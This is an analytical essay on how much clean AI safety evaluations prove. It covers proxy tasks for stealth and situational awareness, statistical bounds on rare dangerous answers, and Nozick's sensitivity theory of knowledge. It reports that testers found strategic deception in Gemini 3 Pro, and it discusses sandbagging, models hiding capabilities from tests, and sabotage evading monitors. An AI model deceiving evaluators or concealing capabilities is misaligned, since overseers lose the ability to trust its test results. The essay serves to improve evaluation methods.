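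Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, also solved three of eleven and one of four. In many cases it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was much better at the cybersecurity challenges. A generally stronger model is unlikely to have lost these abilities. The lower scores might be due to chance or to a change in what the model tends to do on such tasks. If the model's tendencies changed, the tests partly measure propensity, and a low score is weaker evidence of inability.

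Google relied on this argument when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind accepted that this might affect users but considered severe harm very unlikely, citing the failed proxy tasks as evidence that the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company describes this part of its testing as exploratory and did not tie it to formal criteria for accepting risk.

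Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the external review, now uses stealth and situational awareness to define a "tracked" level, above which Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment. In that assessment, Google may use evidence about propensity, such as evidence that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google deems the risk acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required". Google's confidence about misalignment below the tracked level therefore still depends on an inability argument.

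### What would have made the evidence strong

Better tests could have ruled out several of the rival explanations. The external reviewers wanted Google to test the whole system it would deploy, including its tools and memory, over many sessions. They also wanted a wider range of awareness tasks. Google's account of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models, using those facts and seeking new information, but the tasks mostly tested whether a model would remove an obstacle.

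Matched tasks would also help explain a failure. Suppose a model can handle a queue of customer complaints, plan its work and use its tools when it has nothing to hide, but fails when the same job requires concealment. A lack of stealth would then explain the failure better than bad planning would. Testers could try the tasks on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If that model failed too, the tasks would be too hard to show that any model lacks it.

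None of this would rule out sandbagging, which is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness. A model aware enough to recognise the tests might hide that awareness, so Google would be assuming part of what it wanted to prove if it took the failures at face value. The reviewers suggested examining the model's internals and using elicitation methods designed to expose hidden capabilities. Even perfect tests of stealth would be of little use if a model could do severe harm without it, so Google would also need better evidence that such harm requires these capabilities, such as records of how often its human reviewers and monitors catch sabotage in realistic exercises.

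A developer can instead make inability one argument among several. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims that its model is weak at deception on complex tasks. It also argues that the model lacks consistent dangerous goals, and it describes monitoring and related safeguards. Anthropic admits that it is not highly confident in its elicitation of the relevant capabilities. This uncertainty weakens its case less than it would weaken one based on inability alone, provided that the other arguments do not fail for the same reason.

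The reviewers doubt that behavioural tests alone could ever be enough for a decision this serious. They say that in other industries, developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. Better proxy tasks might give much stronger evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks stealth but still leave a chance of error far above one in a billion.

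## The view that clean tests put a number on how rare a behaviour is

Nobody can show by outside testing that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, but testers can rule out much higher rates. An evaluator who sends hundreds of prompts and gets no dangerous answer has some reason to think the model rarely gives dangerous answers to prompts of that kind, and can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on how often it does. Some researchers want developers to report that limit, or show that the rate is below a threshold, rather than just say they found nothing.

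### The miss rate and the rule of three

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a proportion *p* of prompts, and that the prompts are independent trials, like tosses of the same coin. The chance of a harmless answer to one prompt is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is

miss rate = (1 − p)ⁿ

The evaluator in the running example sent 520 prompts to look for a capability that would show on 1 prompt in 1,000. Her miss rate is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 0.59. If the model had the capability, a test like hers would miss it about 59% of the time.

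She can also use the formula to find which rates would make her clean result surprising, which by convention means less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 0.57%, or 1 in 174. At any higher rate, she would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, so she can report 0.57% as an upper bound with 95% confidence. This bound does not exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would take 2,995 clean prompts to exclude with the same confidence.

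The upper bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 5%.

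Researchers can easily mistake the result of too few trials for a real absence. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models used tools that failed at random, at various rates. At the three lowest rates, the experimenters recorded no failures in any of 90 cells because they had run too few trials. On a graph, this would have looked exactly like the sudden collapse in the models' behaviour that the experimenters had predicted.

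### Prompts that resemble one another

Real test prompts are rarely independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next. The standard correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. If the evaluator's prompts came in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, her 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent ones, and her upper bound would rise to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it would rise to about 2%. These figures are approximate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs recommends modelling the correlation directly for a published bound.

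The same problem arises when testers collect several answers to each prompt. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to users. Even with that count, they could not treat the 1,640 answers as independent, because one of the four prompts had produced a bad answer about half the time.

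### How far a clean result should change a belief

To work out how likely it is that the model has the capability, the evaluator needs a likelihood ratio rather than an upper bound on a rate. The ratio is the probability of her result if the model has the capability, divided by the probability of that result if it does not. In her example, a model without the capability would always produce a clean result, so the ratio equals the miss rate, 0.59. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio lowers her probability that the model has the capability from 1% to 0.6%, and her colleague's from 30% to 20%. After 5,000 clean prompts, the ratio would be 0.0067 and her probability would be about 1 in 15,000.

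Kaur mostly compares two models that both sometimes give dangerous answers, one of them half as often as the other. This suits a developer who claims to have halved the rate. If the higher rate is p and there are n prompts, the ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts and a higher rate of 1 in 100, it is about 0.07, so a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 0.97, so a clean result is hardly evidence at all. The ratios differ because testers should expect about five dangerous answers among 520 prompts at a rate of 1 in 100, but none from either model when the higher rate is 1 in 10,000.

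The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts that testers need for each of four rates. The rows about odds compare each rate with half that rate. Comparing a rate with zero instead takes about half as many prompts.

| Aim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Get the miss rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
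| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most about 100,000 independent prompts. If so, no clean result could even halve the odds that a behaviour occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The change in odds that testers need depends on their starting odds and on how bad a mistake would be.

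Kaur goes further in one place, saying that a null result provides almost no evidence about whether a model is capable at all, however many prompts it covers. That is true only when the number of prompts, multiplied by the rate at which a capable model would show the capability, is small. If that rate is 1 prompt in 1,000, 5,000 clean prompts are strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

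Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single dangerous answer. This is correct for 520 prompts and a choice between rates of 1% and 0.5%, but slightly misleading, because both results favour the lower rate. A 1% rate would produce about five dangerous answers, so getting only one also points towards 0.5%. When one rate is twice the other, a single dangerous answer in 520 favours the higher rate only if the higher rate is below about 0.27%. But if the question is whether the model can produce the dangerous output at all, one confirmed example settles it.

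### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven of them are large enough to have a less than 5% chance of missing a behaviour that appears on 1 prompt in 100. If the behaviour appears on only 1 prompt in 1,000, even the largest suite has a 12% chance of missing it, and AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, has a 59% chance.

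All eight suites do worse at comparing models. It takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model gives dangerous answers 0.5% of the time and another 1% of the time. The suites' chances of detecting this difference range from 15% to 59%. A developer could therefore use most of them to show that a model gives dangerous answers less than 1% of the time, but not to show that the rate has halved since the last version.

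These figures depend only on the number of prompts, which makes some of the suites look more useful than they are. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A perfect score on either would be little evidence of how often a model gives dangerous answers, however many prompts it had.

### Testing against a threshold

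A developer could instead set a threshold for an acceptable rate in advance and test whether the model is below it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), treat this as a one-sided test. Testers assume that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at the threshold rate or above, and reject this only if it would make their results very unlikely. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone claiming that the capability is absent, and a test with too few trials cannot show that the model is below the threshold.

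If the model never succeeds, this gives the same result as the rule of three. With a threshold of 1%, testers need 299 trials without a success. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 trials, well below the threshold, would still fail this test 26% of the time, because a single success means failure. If testers instead ran 473 trials and allowed one success, they would have the same protection against clearing a dangerous model, and this model's chance of failing would drop to about 8%.

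Evaluators can also check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this kind of sequential test cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% when the model lacks the capability, without weakening the guarantees. However, in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove a result implying that no valid procedure, sequential or otherwise, can clear a model with 95% confidence on fewer than about 3/*p* clean trials on average, where *p* is the threshold. Sequential testing can therefore save trials compared with a larger test that allows a few successes, but it cannot improve on the rule of three.

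Developers usually test for several capabilities, which gives them several chances to clear a model wrongly. For 20 capabilities, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by 20, so each capability needs about twice as many clean trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on Simes's method, which ranks the results and holds all but the strongest to a less strict standard. A developer needs a correction if it reports on each capability separately and wants to avoid even one wrong clearance. If it claims only that all 20 are below their thresholds, and makes the claim only when all 20 tests pass, the ordinary 5% standard is enough, because even one capability above its threshold would block the claim at least 95% of the time.

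Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had reported negative findings from too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

### The limit that software engineers found in 1993

Engineers ran into the same difficulty when computers began to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait more than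 a million years, on average, to see it fail once, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at the same time.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month in use and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. Language models partly share this advantage, because a developer can run many copies in parallel and collect a million answers without waiting for customers. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging the outputs had become more important as a result. A developer with a million answers needs a program to mark them, and if the program overlooks one kind of dangerous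 answer, collecting more answers will not fix that.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed in their original paper that an engineer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and sees no failure in 1,000 hours, should expect a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without one. Much the same holds for prompts. If the evaluator had begun by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after her 520 clean prompts she should expect a 50% chance that the next 520 will be clean, and only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the next million will be. But she actually began 99% sure that the model lacked the capability, so after the same 520 prompts she should be 99.4% sure that the next million will be clean.

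The difference between 1 in 2,000 and 99.4% comes entirely from what the evaluator believed before the test. One response is to choose a neutral starting point, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different "neutral" choices can lead to conflicting advice after zero events, and that choosing one out of caution can backfire when people use it to make decisions. It recommends using all the available information, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". That seems right, but it also shows how little the test contributed. The evaluator was at 99% before she sent a single prompt, and the test raised that to 99.4%. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion about software. An engineer who tests a program for only 1,000 hours can end up giving it an even chance of running for a million hours without failure only if she essentially believed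 that from the start.

A developer's record can support a belief that its next model is harmless, though perhaps not a very strong one. If an evaluator knows only that a developer's last ten models were all harmless, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of being harmless. This assumes that the eleventh model is relevantly like the others, which is doubtful if the developer built it to be more capable. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model to prevent a dangerous answer it gave, the earlier clean results came from a different model, and the retraining may have introduced a new problem.

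### Why the test needs a positive control

All these calculations start from a rate at which the capability would show, such as 1 prompt in 1,000. No model has a single such rate. As Kaur points out, the rate depends on the model, the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat being tested for and the sampling. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software, noting that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw unsupported conclusions about which system is safer by comparing attack success rates (the share of attacks that work) that were not measured in comparable ways.

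To interpret a null result, an evaluator therefore needs two facts about her procedure: how often it would succeed on a model with the capability, which Kaur calls q₁, and how often it would appear to succeed on a model without it, q₀. The likelihood ratio after *n* independent runs is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of models with the capability and 10% of those without it. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine. Testers would need about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to shift the odds between behaviour rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 by the same factor. This is a strong argument for spending money on better elicitation before more prompts.

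A high success rate is not enough, however, if the campaign also "succeeds" against 85% of models without the capability. One failure then reduces the odds that the model has the capability by only a third, and five failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. This could happen if graders accept confident nonsense as a weapon design, or if the testers' prompts supply the knowledge that the model lacks.

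The only direct way to measure q₁ is to try the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the capability in them. The rule of three applies to this measurement too. If testers find the capability in the control on 20 runs out of 20, they can be 95% confident only that their miss rate on that model is below about 14%. If an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the last answer, that counts as one run. A second run has to start again with a different expert, or at least with nothing carried over from the first.

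A control is useful only if it resembles the model under test. Researchers may have trained the capability into the control so thoroughly that any reasonable prompt brings it out, whereas the new model might show it only under an unusual prompt. The problem is worse if the new model is sandbagging and the control is not. In either case, the measured miss rate would be too low, and the evaluator would trust her null result too much.

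### From test prompts to real use

Even a well-measured rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that would show whether they do.

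A clean test places no limit on the rate of dangerous answers in real use without some assumption that connects the two, because all the dangerous answers might come from prompts that the test left out. For example, if no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, then the rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, and the evaluator's 520 clean prompts give an upper bound of 5.7% instead of 0.57%. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study claims that must hold in several environments at once, and show that the number of tests needed depends on how far apart the environments are by a statistical measure of distance.

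Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk in use. In this case, the unsafe behaviour has a trigger that is common in use but so rare in testing that the whole test would include it at most a few times. The trigger could be something ordinary, such as a file format that customers use every day but testers never thought to include.

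Real use also differs from a test in how many attempts people make and how much progress they lose with each failure. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether two Gemini models could complete a four-step task. They started each model ten times from a prepared position at the beginning of each step, and each model failed all 40 runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts a model could make while this record still gave 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task was below 1%. The limit is 185 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

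Both figures assume that a model in use is never more likely to succeed at a step than it was when started from the prepared position, whatever happened in earlier steps. This would be false if success at one step made success at the next more likely. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of two steps. If the steps are independent, it has a 1% chance of succeeding at both on its first try. But if it succeeds at both when it chooses the right approach at the start, and fails at both otherwise, the chance is 10%. Evaluators cannot tell which is the case from runs that start separately at each step.

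## The view that knowledge requires a test that would have caught the capability

The evaluator's test in the running example misses the capability about 59% of the time, so if the model had the capability, she would probably still have seen 520 harmless answers and believed that it was absent. According to a theory that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1981, she therefore does not know that the capability is absent, even though her belief is true and she has some evidence for it.

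### Nozick's definition

Nozick's main idea is that someone who knows a claim would not have believed it if it had been false. How the person came to believe it also matters. Melchior (2022), in *Précis on Knowing and Checking*, gives the definition that takes this into account. Someone knows a claim p by a method M if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. the person believes p by using M;
3. in the nearest possible worlds where p is false and the person uses M to find out whether p is true, they do not come to believe p by M;
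4. in the nearest possible worlds where p is true and the person uses M to find out whether it is, they do come to believe p by M.

The third requirement is the sensitivity condition. Philosophers call the fourth adherence.

In the example, p is "the model lacks the capability", and M is the method of sending the 520 prompts and believing p if every answer is harmless. The evaluator meets the first, second and fourth conditions, because p is true, she believes it, and a model without the capability would always answer every prompt harmlessly. She fails the sensitivity condition, because a model with the capability would probably do the same.

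With 5,000 prompts, the evaluator would miss the capability less than 1% of the time. But she would still miss it in a few of the nearest possible worlds, and the definition requires her to catch it in all of them. Read strictly, it rules out knowledge from any finite number of random prompts. Some defenders of the idea, including Sherrilyn Roush and José Zalabardo, use probabilities instead of possible worlds (Zhao 2025, *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*). An evaluator could meet a probabilistic condition with a low enough miss rate, though someone would have to decide how low is enough.

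Nozick included the method because of a case about a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was well, to spare her the worry. So she would have believed he was well either way, yet she still seems to know it, because she can see him. Similarly, suppose an evaluator at an AI company runs an excellent test and finds nothing, but if the model had been dangerous, her managers would have cancelled the test and sent her a reassuring memo. She can still know that the model is harmless, because her belief comes from the test.

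The evaluator's method is better described as "sending the prompts and seeing what comes back" than as "believing that the model is harmless because of these 520 harmless answers". Under the second description, she would have the 520 harmless answers in every world where she used the method, so she would always believe that the model was harmless, and no test could meet the condition. Wallbridge (2016) makes the general point in *Sensitivity and Higher-Order Knowledge* that if using the same method means having exactly the same evidence, nobody's beliefs ever meet the condition.

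Fred Dretske had proposed something very similar in 1971. He held that people know a claim only if they have a conclusive reason for it, one they would not have had if the claim had been false. The evaluator's reason is her set of 520 harmless answers, and she would probably have had it even if the model had the capability. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly treats the two accounts as one because they give the same results in the main cases.

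### Lottery tickets and brains in vats

The condition is appealing because someone can have a true belief and good evidence but still not seem to know. Suppose Omar has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. The draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. Given the odds, Omar correctly believes that his ticket has lost. Most people would say he does not know this until he hears the result.

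Omar doesn't need a higher probability to know that he lost. If he looked up the winning number in a newspaper, he would know, even if newspapers misprint such numbers more often than once in a million times. The sensitivity condition explains the difference. If his ticket had won, he would still have believed from the odds that it had lost, but not after reading the newspaper. The evaluator in the running example is only 99.4% sure after her test, much less sure than Omar. If Omar doesn't know from the odds that he lost, her high probability can't be enough to make her belief knowledge either.

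The condition also explains why some beliefs that are true by luck are not knowledge. In *Sensitivity Actually*, Blome-Tillmann describes a woman called Hannah who turns on her television and sees Roger Federer win the Wimbledon final. Because of a technical fault, the broadcaster is showing last year's match, and Federer happens to have just won this year's final too. Hannah has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. The tester whose faulty software logs every answer as harmless is in the same position, because the software would have logged the same result if the model had the capability.

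Finally, the condition explains why sceptical arguments are both troubling and hard to accept. If you were a brain in a vat, stimulated by a computer to have exactly the experiences you are having now, you would still believe that you were not one, so on Nozick's account you do not know that you are not. But he allows that you know you have hands, because if you had none, you would probably have lost them in something like a car accident, and you would have noticed.

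Blome-Tillmann thinks these explanations fail. Suppose Hannah comes to believe that either Federer has just won or 4657 is a prime number, only because of what she saw on television. 4657 is prime, so there is no possible world in which her claim is false, and her belief meets the condition automatically. But she does not know the claim, apparently for the same reason that she does not know Federer won. Blome-Tillmann concludes that failing the condition was never the real reason she lacked knowledge, and that the rival safety condition does better. Melchior replies that we should also consider impossible worlds, in which 4657 is not prime. This would let the condition distinguish good from bad ways of believing necessary truths, but many philosophers are wary of impossible worlds.

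This problem could arise in AI evaluation. If all the random choices are fixed, arithmetic determines what a network with given weights outputs for a given prompt. Suppose an evaluator identifies a model by its exact weights and believes that this network never produces a certain sequence of text. If she is right, her claim is necessarily true, like a fact about prime numbers, so her belief meets the condition even if she never ran a test. To ask a useful question, she has to identify the model by a description that a network with different weights could have fit, such as "the model that the company finished training in March".

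### Rubbish chutes and golfers

Evaluators reach most of their conclusions about untested prompts by induction, reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A common objection to the sensitivity condition is that it rules out much of the knowledge people get this way.

Ernest Sosa gave the best-known example. In the version Zhao discusses, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his high-rise building. He knows that the chute has never failed and is well maintained. A few moments later, he correctly believes that the bag is in the basement. If it had not arrived, it would presumably have snagged on the way down, and Ernie, unaware of this, would still have believed it was in the basement. His belief therefore fails the condition, but he seems to know where the bag is.

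In Jonathan Vogel's example, sixty golfers are about to play a short but difficult hole, and a man believes that they will not all get a hole-in-one. He would have believed this even if all sixty were going to get one. Some people might reply that this is a lottery with extreme odds, and that the man does not know the outcome any more than someone with a lottery ticket does. Vogel also has more ordinary examples. In one, you leave a glass of lemonade with ice cubes on the patio for four hours in 35-degree heat. You seem to know that the ice has melted, although you would have believed this even if somebody had moved the glass to the fridge.

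One possible reply is that these people do not know. According to the philosopher Kelly Becker, Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely to be in the basement. Zhao objects that we take ourselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. Zhao adds that many philosophers think people should assert only what they know, and Ernie can properly say that the bag is in the basement. An evaluator could accept Becker's view more easily, because she can report a probability instead of saying that the capability is absent. But her figure of 0.6% is only as reliable as the starting figure of 1%, so she would still have to show that she knows the probability.

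Wallbridge, in a later article that Zhao discusses, defends the condition by arguing that Ernie meets it. The chute is so reliable that it would take something close to a miracle for the bag to snag. If the bag were not in the basement, it would more likely be because Ernie had been busy and never dropped it, or because the building had closed the chute for maintenance. In either case, he would not believe that the bag was in the basement. Wallbridge lets the imagined world differ from ours before the moment when the bag should have arrived. Philosophers call this backtracking, and they disagree about when it is legitimate.

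### Ravens and exam grades

Melchior replies to both Becker and Wallbridge that some inductive beliefs meet the condition and others fail it, even when the evidence seems equally good. For example, Carl has seen many ravens, all black, and correctly infers that the next one will be black. If it had not been black, it would have been a rare albino, and the ravens he had already seen would still have been black. He would have made the same inference, so his belief fails the condition.

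Rachel is waiting for her exam grade. She asks many other students, some better prepared than she was and some worse, and they all got a B, so she infers that she did too. She is right, but she does not know why. Her lazy examiner rolled a die and gave everyone the same grade. If Rachel had not got a B, the die would have landed differently and the other students would have reported another grade. She would then not have believed that she got a B, so her belief meets the condition. The verdicts on Carl and Rachel are the same with or without backtracking.

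In Melchior's example, Carl and Rachel have observed the same number of cases, the new case is equally similar to the old ones, and neither has evidence against the conclusion. It then seems arbitrary to say that Rachel knows and Carl does not. This is a good objection to treating the condition as a requirement for knowledge. But an evaluator has reason to care about the difference, because only Rachel's sample would have changed if her conclusion had been false.

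An evaluator's inference could resemble either of theirs. Suppose the company could easily have trained its model on a large collection of virology papers, and that this training would have led the model to give dangerous answers to many kinds of question. In the nearest world where the model has the capability, dangerous answers would then appear throughout the test. They would have a common cause, as the students' grades do, and the evaluator's belief would meet the condition. Now suppose instead that the capability would have shown only on a prompt that nobody tried. The evaluator would have collected exactly the same answers even if the model had the capability, so her belief fails the condition, as Carl's does.

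The running example is closer to Carl's case, because the model's answers would probably all have been harmless even if it had the capability. An inability argument based on proxy tasks is meant to be closer to Rachel's case, since a capable model should have passed the tasks.

Rachel does not know that her examiner uses a die, so she cannot tell that her belief meets the condition. An evaluator may be in the same position. For a safety case, the evaluator would need both a belief that meets the condition and evidence about how the capability would have shown if the model had it, for instance from a positive control or from experiments with models trained to conceal an ability.

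Conclusions about what has stayed the same since a test raise a further problem. In another of Melchior's cases, Sarah has seen Tim in a red T-shirt all day and believes, half an hour after they part, that he is still wearing it. Suppose he is on a mountain without a spare shirt, but could easily have picked another colour that morning. Her belief then meets the condition as long as we allow backtracking, the inference that if he were not in red now, he would not have been in red earlier either. If he always hikes in red but is now in town, where he could have changed, her belief fails the condition. An evaluator who tested a model last month should likewise ask whether it could have changed since. If the company has kept the same weights and software, a model with the capability now would also have had it during the test. If the company updates the model every week, last month's test might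 have found nothing even if the current version has the capability.

### Where the method comes in

Zhao argues that the sensitivity condition gives the wrong answer in some cases, whichever way its defenders include the method. In the version defined above, we suppose that the claim is false and that the person still uses the same method, then ask whether they would believe the claim. In the other version, we suppose only that the claim is false, then ask whether the person would believe it by the same method. Anyone who would have used a different method automatically passes this second version.

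Both versions give the right answer about Nozick's grandmother. Now suppose her eyesight is so bad that she cannot tell a sick person from a healthy one. If her grandson had been ill, the family would still have kept him away and told her he was well. Her belief meets the second version's condition, because she would have relied on what the family told her and not on her eyes. But she does not know by looking that he is well. The first version gives the right answer, because she would still have believed he was well if she had looked at him when he was sick.

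Ernie's case works the other way, because his method includes seeing the bag go down the chute. The first version therefore requires us to imagine that he dropped the bag and it failed to arrive. In that case it must have snagged, and his belief fails. Only the second version allows the worlds Wallbridge describes, in which Ernie never dropped the bag. Zhao concludes that the first version excludes too much inductive knowledge, while the second counts some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge.

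Evaluators could run into the same difficulty. Suppose that a tester's software logs every answer as harmless, but that the company would have sent a model with the capability to a specialist laboratory instead of to her. On the second version, her belief that the model is harmless meets the condition, although her test is worthless. Judging a test therefore requires the first version, which asks what this test would have shown on a model with the capability. The first version gives an implausible result for Ernie, which is a reason to doubt that knowledge always requires meeting it, but not a reason to stop asking that question about tests.

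### Knowing a claim but not what follows from it

The sensitivity condition also conflicts with closure, the principle that someone who knows one claim, and knows that it implies a second, can come to know the second by inferring it. Dretske's example was a visitor to a zoo who sees a zebra in a pen. She seems to know that it is a zebra, since another animal, such as a rhinoceros, would have looked different. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule painted to look like one. But if it had been a painted mule, she would have believed the same things she believes now. On the sensitivity condition, she therefore knows that it is a zebra but does not know that it is not a painted mule.

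Suppose an evaluator has a much better test than the one in the running example. A model that had acquired the capability in any ordinary way would have shown it dozens of times, and this model never has. Her belief that the model cannot do the dangerous task therefore meets the condition. If the model cannot do the task, then it is not perfectly hiding an ability to do it. But her belief that it is not perfectly hiding the ability fails the condition, because if it were, she would have seen the same answers and believed the same thing. She would have to report that she knows the model cannot do the task, but does not know that it isn't perfectly hiding an ability to do it.

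The philosopher Keith DeRose called sentences like this "abominable conjunctions". A developer that published one would alarm its readers, because the second half seems to contradict the first.

Nozick considered the failure of closure a strength of his theory. A sceptic could argue that an evaluator does not know that the model is not concealing the capability perfectly, and that she therefore does not know that it cannot do the task. Nozick would accept the first claim but deny that the second follows. On his view, evaluators could know that a capability is absent even though no behavioural test can rule out perfect concealment.

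Alspector-Kelly suggests that such sentences sound bad mainly when people say them about themselves. A couple read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While the wife buys coffee, the husband asks at the ticket office whether the timetable has changed and learns that it has not. If someone asked him whether his wife knew when the train left, he would say yes, but he would not say that she knew the timetable was still correct, because only he had checked. Similarly, a second team that had ruled out concealment by other means could say that the evaluator knows the model cannot do the task but does not know that it is not hiding anything. This makes the idea less absurd, but it is little help to an evaluator who has to write her own report.

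Giving up closure in this one case is difficult. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model cannot do the task. She can infer that either it cannot do the task or it is not a perfect hider. But a model that cannot do the task is not a perfect hider, so this "either–or" claim is logically equivalent to the claim that the model is not a perfect hider. If she can know the first claim, she should be able to know the second. Nozick accepted that people can come to know an "either–or" claim by inferring it from one of its parts, and that they can come to know whatever is logically equivalent to what they know. As Alspector-Kelly points out, Nozick could not consistently accept both and still deny that the evaluator could know that the model is not a perfect hider.

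Saul Kripke found an even more awkward case, in which a region has many fake barns that look real from the road, but only the real ones are red. A driver who doesn't know this sees a red barn. If it had not been a red barn, it would not have looked like one, so her belief that it is a red barn meets the condition. But if it had not been a barn at all, it would have been a fake of another colour, and she would still have believed it was a barn. On the simple version of the condition, she knows that it is a red barn but does not know that it is a barn. Defenders reply that she inferred "barn" from "red barn", and would not have made this inference from a fake of another colour. Alspector-Kelly is not satisfied, because the driver has no idea that the colour matters and so doesn't seem to know either claim.

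*In Defense of Sensitivity* (Black and Murphy, 2007) tries to keep both closure and a version of the condition. It builds on a suggestion of DeRose's about strange possibilities, such as being an intelligent dog that always wrongly thinks it has hands. If you were such a dog, you would still believe that you were not, yet you seem to know that you are not. The paper proposes that you can know this because being such a dog would not explain how your actual method led you to a false belief about your hands. This does not seem to help the evaluator. If the model were a perfect hider, that would explain well how she came to be wrong by sending prompts and reading the answers.

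### Knowing without checking

*Knowing and Checking* (Melchior 2019) argues that the sensitivity condition is required for checking a claim but plausibly not for knowing it. Someone has checked that p is true if they intentionally used a method to determine whether it is, the method has the right features, and it correctly indicated that p is true. The most important feature is that the method would not have indicated p if p had been false. This rules out tossing a coin to find out whether a car's brakes work, as well as methods that always give the same answer, such as the software that logs every reply as harmless.

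This fits Ernie's case well. Siscoe points out in *Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* that Ernie seems to know that the rubbish is in the basement, but he has not checked. To check, he would have to go down and look.

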